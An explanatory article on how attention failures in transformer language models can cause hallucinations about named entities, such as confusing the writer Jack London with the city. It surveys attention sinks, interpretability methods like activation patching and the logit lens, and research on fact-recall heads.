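# Attention failures as a cause of hallucination in transformer language models

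## How does a transformer decide which words of a prompt matter?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central part is attention, a computation that copies information between words in proportions that depend on the words themselves.

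Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or contradicts the prompt. Some hallucinations look like mistakes about which words of the prompt matter. For example, if a user asks, "Where was the novelist Jack London born?", a model may name a place in England instead of San Francisco because the word "London" has too much influence. Researchers have traced errors of this general sort to particular components of a network, but they disagree about whether attention causes the errors or the model lacks the fact.

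### From text to numbers and back

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). The user usually cares about an entity, meaning the particular person, place, organisation or work that the prompt is about. A name is the string of tokens that refers to an entity, and several entities can share one. "London" can refer to the English capital, a city in Ontario or, with "Jack" in front, a writer who died in 1916, so the model needs the surrounding words to determine which is meant.

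The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every token position has its own. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

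$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what the heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. Models also rescale each vector before a layer reads it, which the equation omits. Earlier experiments that Yuksekgonul and colleagues review suggest that MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. But an MLP layer sees only one position at a time, so it takes attention heads to bring a fact from the words about Jack London to the place where the answer begins.

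After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to produce a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

### Inside one attention head

Each head runs the same calculation with its own learned matrices. At the end of the Jack London question, where the answer will start, a head multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at each position by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key, $k_j$. It then scores each key against the query by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high score means that the two vectors line up.

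$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Training determines both the query and the key, and neither has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. The common description of the query as a question and the key as a label is still a fair first approximation.

The raw scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries per head, as in the original transformer, raw scores would typically be around 8 in size. The researchers suspected that scores that large would leave almost no gradient for training, so they scaled them down.

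The head next converts the scores into attention weights, using a function called softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Word order therefore matters. In "the novelist Jack London", the position of "London" can draw on "novelist". In "Jack London, the novelist", "novelist" comes after "London", so the model has to combine the two at a later position.

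Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a word can lose weight when another word's score rises, even if its own score stays the same. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe this constraint as a budget of exactly one that every head must allocate in full.

In an invented example that ignores all other tokens, the head assigns scores of 4 to "London", 2 to "Jack" and 1 to "novelist". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the first row of the table. The other rows change one score at a time.

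| Invented scores | "London" | "Jack" | "novelist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| London 4, Jack 2, novelist 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| novelist raised to 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| London raised to 6 | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, so modest changes in score can produce lopsided weights. A one-point lead makes a token's weight 2.7 times that of another token, and a two-point lead makes it 7.4 times. Raising the score of "novelist" by two points multiplies its weight by almost six and lowers the weight of "Jack" from 11% to 9%, even though the score of "Jack" stays the same. Raising the score of "London" by two points leaves the other words with almost no weight.

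So far the head has settled only where to read. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns the vector at each position into a value, $v_j$, which holds the content on offer there. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the total into a vector that the model can add to the residual stream:

$$\text{head output at } i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

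Vaswani and colleagues write everything up to the output projection in one line, with the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Elhage and colleagues draw two conclusions from this arithmetic. First, the heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. Second, separate parts of each head determine which tokens it reads from ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) and what it takes from them ($W_V$ and $W_O$). A head can therefore go wrong in which tokens it reads from or in what it takes from them.

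The 84% weight on "London" in the toy example could be appropriate. By the middle of the network, earlier layers have already mixed "novelist" and "Jack" into the vector at that position, so it may contain the facts about the writer. But the vector may also still mostly represent a city, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

Many recent models use softmax attention in only some of their layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, list Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 among these hybrids. Kimi K3 has 24 layers that attend over the whole text and 69 that use linear attention, by the count of Rizwan and colleagues. A linear layer keeps a running memory $S_t$ of fixed size. At each token it fades the old memory by a factor $F_t$ and writes in the new key and value, and the query then reads from the result:

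$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t W_O$$

Tokens here compete for space in a limited memory, and no softmax forces their shares to add up to 1. This competition differs from the one in a softmax head, so results about softmax heads do not automatically carry over.

### Why a large weight can move little information

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1. The attention contribution is the vector that a head actually moves from one position to another:

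$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

The size of a word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of its transformed value, $v_j W_O$. With the toy weights, if the transformed value has length 1 for "London" and length 8 for "Jack" (again, invented numbers), the contribution from "London" has length 0.84 and the contribution from "Jack" has length 0.91. "Jack" therefore contributes slightly more than "London" with about an eighth of the weight.

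Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that this happens in practice. They studied BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in missing words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In one head the lengths of the transformed vectors ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so an eightfold difference is plausible. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens had short vectors, so weight and length tended to cancel out. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator but only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of very common words through the length of their vectors, and hardly at all through the weights.

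The same mismatch between attention weight and contribution appears in newer models, which generate text in a way BERT does not. It is most visible at the first token. Attention weights are therefore weak evidence of what influenced an answer. The length of the contribution vector is better evidence, but it is still incomplete because a long vector can point in a direction that does not affect the relevant logits.

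### Attention sinks

Often no token is useful to an attention head, but the head's weights must still add up to 1. In most trained transformers, the spare weight goes to the first token, typically a marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern the attention sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest of those they compared, so by default the head adds almost nothing. They also counted sinks in the Llama 3.1 models, which Meta released in 2024. In the largest, 78% of the 16,128 heads gave the opening marker an average weight of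 at least 0.8, compared with 46% of the 1,024 heads in the smallest. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters.

There is good evidence that the sum-to-1 rule is at least partly responsible for attention sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models that computed each token's weight from its own score alone, without dividing by a total, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which can reduce that output to almost nothing. The average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

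Barbero and colleagues argue that training favours idle heads because many layers of mixing would otherwise blur the vectors at different positions together. When they removed the opening marker from Gemma 7B's input, swapping a single word (for instance "greatest" for "best") disturbed the other vectors much more than it did with the marker in place.

Attention sinks persist in some recent designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that many heads attended heavily to the first token. It tried adding a separate, learnable sink to receive that attention, but dropped the idea because the first token still received it in several heads.

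Sinks are mostly a nuisance for anyone tracing an error, because a small weight on the identifying words can mean either that a rival word has taken most of the weight or that the head is idle. If an opening marker with a score of 6 is added to the toy example, it takes 86% of the weight. "London" drops to 12%, "Jack" to 2% and "novelist" to less than 1%, but "London" still has 7.4 times the weight of "Jack", as before.

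Some researchers connect sinks with hallucination. Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, studied models that describe images, where text and image tokens compete for the same attention. They report that 88.4% of hallucination errors came within five steps of a sink token, by which they mean punctuation and words such as "and". These tokens are so common in descriptive prose that many correct words also fall within five steps of one. Without a comparison of the rates for errors and correct words, the figure is weak evidence that sinks cause hallucination.

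### Tools for tracing an error

Ablation means setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, to see what changes. If a model stops answering "England" when a researcher ablates one head, that head was helping to produce the answer. The average is often safer, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that component in training.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. One might run the Jack London question, then run the same question about Jack Kerouac, who came from Lowell, Massachusetts, and replace one head's output in the second run with its output from the first. If the answer moves from Lowell towards San Francisco, that output carries information about which writer the user meant. The method can also show what a head does not depend on. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai,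 Cooney and Nanda (2023) patched heads that read mainly from the relation in a prompt, such as "country" in the fact "Colosseum, country, Italy", where the Colosseum is the subject and Italy is the attribute. Patching these heads did not hurt performance on average, and the researchers concluded that the heads' output does not meaningfully depend on the subject.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, without changing the forward pass. This gives provisional logits for each layer, so a researcher can look for the layer where "England" overtakes "San". The lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but not on every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a trained replacement, shows a prompt on which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before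 layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 model.

Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component. Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can pass one head's output through the unembedding matrix and see how much it raises or lowers each logit. Chughtai and colleagues also split a head's effect by source token, to measure how much of the push towards "England" came from "London" and how much from "born". They warn that this can mislead in longer prompts, where a token's position may hold information from other tokens. The method also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later layers.

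Finding out what the model would have answered if a component had behaved differently requires ablation or patching. The logit lens and direct logit attribution do not show this.

### What counts as an attention failure

Attention can fail by giving one term too much influence, as when "London" pulls the answer towards England. It can also give too little influence to the words that identify the entity, so that "Jack" and "novelist" hardly affect the result. Or a head can read from the right word but copy the wrong information. The vector at "London" may hold many facts about the writer, and a head might copy Oakland, where he grew up, instead of San Francisco. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that extract irrelevant facts about the correct subject in this way, which they say "misfire".

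Within a single attention head, giving more weight to one word always leaves less for the others. This trade-off is weaker across a whole model, because one head may give "novelist" too little weight while another gives it enough. And when a head attends to the right word but extracts the wrong fact, its attention weights can look the same as they would for a correct answer. "Too much" and "too little" attention therefore have to refer to a word's effect on the answer, ideally measured against a run that the model gets right.

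## What does it look like when a model answers about a name instead of the thing meant?

The simplest way to measure a word's effect on an answer is to change the word and ask again. This needs no access to the inside of a model, so it works on commercial chatbots as well as small open models. The name errors that turn up this way are of four rough kinds:

- The model picks the wrong one of two entities that share a name.
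- It treats a place name inside a longer name, such as the "London" in "Jack London", as a clue to the answer.
- It guesses from how a name sounds.
- Its answer shifts because of a name or place that the prompt mentions only in passing.

The kinds overlap, and one answer can belong to two of them.

### Two entities share a name

Place names are easy to study because so many are duplicates. About a third of the world's named locations share their name with another, according to *Generative AI Experiments*, an undated blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors world news. Within the United States, the figure is 40%.

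The post tests GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so its results are dated. GPT-4 was asked to list every place in a short text, with its state and coordinates. "Champaign" usually means the university city in Illinois, but Ohio has a Champaign too.

| Text given to GPT-4 | Where it put Champaign |
|---|---|
| A man went to school in Champaign | Illinois |
| He went to school in Champaign, near Plumwood (which is in Ohio) | Illinois |
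| He spent his whole life in Ohio; he went to school in Champaign | Illinois |
| He was born in Ohio, died there and never left; he went to school in Champaign | Ohio |
| The same statements, with Champaign first | Illinois |
| He never left Ohio; he went to school in Champaign | Illinois |
| The same text, plus a request to reason about each place's state | Ohio |
| The Plumwood text, plus that request | Illinois |

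GPT-4 usually placed Plumwood correctly in Ohio but still chose the Champaign 276 miles away over the one 24 miles away. Word order may matter because the vector at "Champaign" cannot include information from an "Ohio" that comes later. But GPT-4 generated its answer after processing both statements and could have combined them then.

The test is rough, because the GDELT Project shows only one run for most of the prompts and a model's replies can vary from run to run. It also calls the Ohio place a city, while GPT-4's answers identify it as a county. Few people would say they went to school "in Champaign" if they meant a county, so Illinois is a fair guess for the sentence on its own, but a bad one for a man who never left Ohio.

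Some newer models respond to an ambiguous place name with a clarifying question instead of a guess. In July 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, sent 2,400 requests to four models with web search, asking for recommendations such as the best estate agent in Warsaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 140 of its 600 requests with a question about which Warsaw, Dublin or Amsterdam the user meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro never did. Confusion still occurs, since Żatuchin needed a scoring rule to exclude recommendations from American cities of the same name. Such mix-ups may start with the pages the search returns, though.

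Search tools make cruder mistakes. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested text encoders, models that match a query to documents. When they used one encoder, EmbeddingGemma-300M, to search for descriptions of Australia, the ten best matches included Austria and Nelson, New Zealand, but not New South Wales or Tasmania. A chatbot that relies on such an encoder could receive documents about the wrong place before its own attention heads process anything.

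### A longer name contains a place name

A model can answer with a piece of the name in its prompt. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, took the name from a random name generator, so the model had no fact to recall. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, likewise answered "Lim" when completing a sentence about the country whose capital is Limanaga, an invented city.

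Ordinary names also cause errors. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested whether models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, could identify people's names that look like something else. The models were more likely to label a person as a location if the name resembled one, and they often completely missed names that resembled minerals, bacteria or syndromes. The test covered labelling, not question answering, so it doesn't show how often a model asked about such a person would answer about the place.

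People who build mapping tools plan for this problem. The model in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) receives a list of place names that do not refer to the place, including the "US" in "US Supreme Court" and the "Paris" in "I asked Paris to help me", with instructions to mark them as not literal.

Rates for this kind of error are hard to find. Many studies of factual recall use CounterFact, a set of fact-completion prompts. Among the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found none in which the answer overlaps with the subject's name.

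### The model guesses from how a name sounds

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Either way the answer is right, but relying on the name would give the wrong answer for someone with a Swedish name who was born in Chicago.

Saynova and colleagues devised PRISM, a recipe for building test sets that separate the two routes. It applies three checks to a prompt and the model's answer:

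1. The answer must be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace. Otherwise the model is just continuing a text.
2. The answer must survive rewording, which means appearing among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. An answer that appears for only one paraphrase counts as guesswork.
3. The answer must not have an obvious shortcut behind it.

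The third check uses several filters. PRISM tests for a guess based on the name by prompting the model with "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and looking for the original answer among the top ten predictions. It tests for a guess based on the wording by replacing the name with "he" or "she" and looking for the original answer again. It also checks whether the answer repeats part of the name.

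An answer counts as exact recall if it is correct, passes all three checks and is about a subject whose Wikipedia page gets enough views that the model has probably memorised the fact. For the shortcut set, Saynova and colleagues used invented names and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a large database of facts. GPT-2 XL answered that "Hirashima Hideyoshi" was a citizen of Japan, apparently because of the name, and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, apparently because of the prompt's wording. The final sets for GPT-2 XL contain 1,322 exact-recall prompts, which cover only 191 facts, and 8,352 shortcut prompts.

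PRISM separates recall from guesses based on a name by discarding doubtful cases, which suits its purpose of supplying clean examples. If the name filter flags "Sweden" as an answer about Astrid Lindgren, PRISM leaves her out of the exact-recall set, even if the model has learned her birthplace. It therefore doesn't establish whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it from her name. The filters also missed two answers from GPT-2 XL, which linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec. Both answers seem to be based on a famous person's surname.

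The filters, when applied to CounterFact, suggest that researchers had not been separating models' recall from guessing. Of the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL gets right, 510 showed signs of a shortcut. About 365, including some of those 510, concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. The PRISM results cover only GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models guess in this way.

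### The same entity under another name

If a model's answer depended only on the entity, the name the user chose for it would not matter. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with Wikipedia's redirects, the alternative titles that lead to the same article. They asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, each under the article's title and at least one other name. The models ranged from Pythia-410M to OLMo 2 32B and GPT-4o-mini.

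Pythia-12B, a 2023 model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms. It also answered "actor" for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of baseball player Stan Coveleski's name, which makes "actor" look like a stock guess for unfamiliar names. Sometimes the less usual name worked better, as when Pythia-12B got José García Castro's sport wrong but answered correctly for his nickname, Pepillo II.

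None of the 13 models was fully consistent. They handled changes in punctuation, accents and spelling well, but did worse with aliases and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*. Larger models were often more consistent.

In a preliminary test on Pythia-12B, switching the name changed whether the model answered correctly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The counts from Nishida and colleagues imply that when the model was right under the usual name, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time.

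Models do share some knowledge between an entity's names, however. Accuracy on a given name rose with how often the training text mentioned the entity under any name, even after the researchers controlled for how often that particular name appeared. For example, what a model learns about David Guetta seems to help it a little when he is called Jack Back.

### A name or place mentioned in passing changes the answer

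Many chatbots receive the user's location along with the question, so that they can recommend a nearby restaurant, for example. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the location is irrelevant. They paired each of 100 open-ended requests with each of 193 countries and counted how often the country's name appeared in the reply. The location was in a short profile above the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or in both.

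| Model | In both | In the system prompt | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

With no location in the prompt, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. When asked for a metaphor involving time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B called time "a tide in Kiribati". Contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to raise the probability of any token already in the prompt, could explain this, but it could not by itself explain why Llama 3.1 8B wrote about residents of Bishkek when the prompt mentioned only Kyrgyzstan.

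Most of these replies are not hallucinations, because a metaphor about Kiribati is not false. Some may even be what a developer wants. One system prompt in the study told the model to "avoid being generic", which could encourage local detail. Still, the experiment shows that an irrelevant place name can change the answers of fairly recent models.

Col and Chan also argue that the profile has an effect even when it contains no place. When they set the location to "Unknown", the leakage rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04% to between 0.48% and 2.86%. This comparison is shaky because the 0.04% counts country names, while the higher rates count replies containing "unknown", an ordinary English word. Some replies did treat the placeholder as a place, as in "the kingdom of Unknown", but the size of the effect is uncertain.

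Names matter much less when a question has a definite answer. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) put facts into short stories, such as one in which a named traveller arrives in a country and heads for its capital, and varied the names. Across nine open models, switching between English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names changed accuracy on English questions by at most 1.1 percentage points. Putting the question in a story often had a larger effect. Gemma 3 12B identified 92.6% of capitals when asked directly but 80.4% when asked through the traveller's story.

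A famous name can influence a model's answer more strongly. A forum post describes an experiment on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the name Mary Mallon. Mallon, better known as "Typhoid Mary", was a cook who spread typhoid without having symptoms. The author described a fictional outbreak and asked the model whether the information justified public health action. The suspected source was named Mary Mallon, a near-miss spelling of that name (Mallan, Mallen or Mallun), or one of 33 common American names. The author also varied the disease and the suspect's job, symptoms and lab result.

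The real name made "yes" more likely than the other names did, and the increase was largest when the lab result was positive. In the typhoid scenarios, the increase was larger for a cook without symptoms than for one with them, which is medically odd but matches Mallon's history. When the author asked what "public health actions" meant, the model put isolating the cook first for Mary Mallon even after a negative test, but did so for the control names only after a positive one.

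The author then used activation patching to trace the effect. The model splits "Mallon" so that its last token is "on". In the first few layers, replacing the internal state at that token with the one from "Mallan" removed the whole effect. By layer 17, more than 90% of the effect had reached the position where the answer forms. The effect starts at the last token of the name partly because the two prompts differ only in that token, so the route it takes afterwards is more informative than where it starts.

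The study is small, and the author reports only preliminary checks on other models and names. The behaviour is also not clearly an error, because a reader who came across a cook called Mary Mallon in a typhoid outbreak might think of the historical Mary Mallon too.

### Why the answer alone does not reveal the cause

GPT-4 may have answered "Illinois" for several reasons. Attention heads may have moved too little information from "Ohio" to the answer. They may have moved enough, but later layers still favoured the better-known city. Or GPT-4 may have known so little about the Ohio Champaign that it defaulted to the familiar one. It did answer "Ohio" for some wordings, which suggests it knew something about that city, but the other explanations remain possible.

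*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the entity the model named was more popular than the correct one. That range includes 50%, which is about what we would expect if the wrong and right answers came from equally popular groups, so it is only modest evidence that popularity causes the errors. If popularity does cause them, a model could name a famous entity instead of the correct one even when its attention heads process the prompt correctly.

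The Jack Back error may also come from missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that Jack Back is David Guetta can't answer correctly, however well its attention heads process the name. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same entity. Its balanced accuracy, which weights matching and non-matching pairs equally, was 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

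Col and Chan attribute the "Unknown" replies to attention, which they suggest favours the structure of a prompt over its meaning. But they measured only the models' output, which other causes could explain equally well.

It is just as hard to tell whether a correct answer came from recall or a shortcut without intervening inside the model. Saynova and colleagues blocked the final position in GPT-2 XL from attending to the subject's name, nine layers at a time. On exact-recall prompts, this cut the probability of the answer by as much as 80%. On shortcut prompts, it made almost no difference on average. Answers based on the prompt's wording became more likely, as one might expect with the name blocked. Answers based on the sound of the name became only slightly less likely, which the researchers could not fully explain.

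## Which attention heads fetch facts about a named entity, and how do they misfire?

When a transformer recalls a fact about a named entity, the information moves through the network in a fairly regular order:

1. In the first few layers, attention heads copy the earlier tokens of the name to its last token. For the novelist, the position of "London" receives "Jack".
2. MLP layers at that last token add attributes associated with the entity, such as his profession and home state.
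3. Later attention heads carry some of those attributes to the final position, where the answer begins.

Most of this account comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). An error about a named entity can start at any of the three steps.

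### How researchers found the sequence

Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

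Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers seemed to contribute most of the effect at that token. Restoring one MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

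Geva and colleagues studied when information reaches the final position in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. They blocked that position from attending to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%. The rest of the prompt mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, so the final position seems to receive the relation before any information about the subject.

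They also applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten early MLP layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Some of the top-scoring tokens were only loosely associated with the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia".

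The last step therefore has to pick one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's output to the final position. At the subject's last token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average.

These figures cover only prompts the models answered correctly. Saynova and colleagues apparently found signs of a shortcut in many of the same GPT-2 XL prompts, so the averages probably mix recall with guessing.

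### How the tokens of a name merge

Early attention heads mostly attend to nearby tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, as we would expect if early layers join first names to last names. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found GPT-2 heads whose weights link "iens" back to "sap" to form "sapiens", and link the halves of two-token entities the same way. The merging seems to happen quickly. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the last piece of a two-piece word attended strongly to the first piece in layers 2 and 3, but only weakly in later layers.

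Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the merging of word pieces in Llama 2 7B to particular attention heads. They split words that the model normally reads as one token, such as "poor" into "po" + "or" and "error" into "err" + "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly. When they copied one attention layer's output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's later state at that position came to resemble "poor" instead of "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful merger, compared with only 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". Three heads in the model's second layer accounted for most of the effect, and the MLP layer then combined their signal with the last piece of the word.

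Llama 2 7B handled "advanced" correctly when it was split into "ad" + "vanced", but not "advance" + "d". With the second split, it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. A model that failed to merge "Jack" with "London" might similarly treat "London" as the city. Busigin and Pinter found the same two-stage process in twelve models, but they tested only single words with artificial splits, so it is uncertain whether names fail in this way.

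Researchers at Google DeepMind used 1,500 athletes to trace how Pythia 2.8B, a 2023 model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. For two-token names, this roughly amounts to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. Five MLP layers then convert the result into a representation from which a simple linear formula can extract the sport. Switching off attention from the third layer onwards made this lookup only slightly less accurate.

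Removing all the text before the athlete's name also made little difference. This may not hold for ambiguous names, because the researchers chose athletes whose sport the model already got right, and the model presumably needs no context to identify most of them. Adding "the novelist" before "Jack London", for example, could still help.

### What attention to "London" can mean

A late head has to read the merged name at "London" in "Jack London" to fetch the writer's birthplace, so a large weight there is not itself an error. The same weight would be more suspicious in a question about London Breed, a former mayor of San Francisco, because "London" comes first and its position cannot contain anything from "Breed". The merged name is at "Breed" instead.

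If a model answers "England" when asked about Jack London, it may have failed to merge the tokens of his name into one entity, leaving a vector that still mostly represents the city. A late attention head then copies "England" from that vector, as it should for a question about London. Alternatively, the tokens may have merged correctly and a late head may have picked the wrong attribute.

Activation patching could help separate these cases, provided that the model knows the birthplace at all. A researcher could replace the vector at "London" with one from a prompt in which the model clearly identifies the writer. If the answer changes to San Francisco, the error was probably in the original vector. If the model still answers "England", the error is more likely in the later heads.

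### Subject, relation and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues examined the last step head by head, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They hand-wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "is in the country of". They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually the highest.

They used direct logit attribution, split by source token. If $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for a possible answer $t$, a head's contribution $c_{ij}$ from token $j$ to the final position $i$ changes the logit of $t$ by

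$$\text{push}_j(t) = c_{ij} \cdot u_t$$

This leaves out the model's final rescaling. Adding up the pushes from the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") gives the subject's share of the head's effect, and adding up those from "is in the country of" gives the relation's share. The researchers averaged each share over all the prompts for a relation, looking at the push towards the correct answer, and then classified the heads by a factor-of-10 rule:

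| Average push towards the right answer | Type of head |
|---|---|
| Over 10 times as much from the subject as from the relation | Subject head |
| Over 10 times as much from the relation as from the subject | Relation head |
| Anything in between | Mixed head |

Among the ten most influential heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off between these types is somewhat arbitrary. A head can also be one type for sports and another for countries.

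Subject heads read the vector at the end of the name and extract a particular type of attribute. One of them extracts "basketball" and no other sport, and it attends strongly to the names of basketball players whatever the prompt is about. Subject heads therefore misfire when the prompt calls for a different attribute. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still make "basketball" a more likely next word.

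This finding complicates the account by Geva and colleagues, in which the relation determines what the final position extracts from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases that fit this account. For example, one country head attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city.

Relation heads attend to words such as "country" and raise the scores of many countries at once. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head gave its highest scores to "territory", "territories" and "countries", and it scored both England and the Netherlands above France. MLP layers at the final position have a similar effect, raising the scores of many answers of the right type without raising the correct one more than the others.

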